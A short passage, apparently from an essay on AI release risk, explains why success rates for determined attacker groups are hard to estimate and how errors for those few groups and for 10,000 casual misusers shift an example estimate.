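The figures for determined groups are even harder to find. Large attacks are too rare to provide a reliable average, and the groups hide what they can do. Researchers can test what a model would add for a skilled team by comparing the work of a team that has it with that of a similar team that doesn't, but they would still have to guess how closely the team resembles a real adversary. In the example, a ten-percentage-point error in the three groups' success rate without the release shifts the estimate by 1,500 units, while an error of the same size for all 10,000 casual misusers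 shifts it by 1,000.
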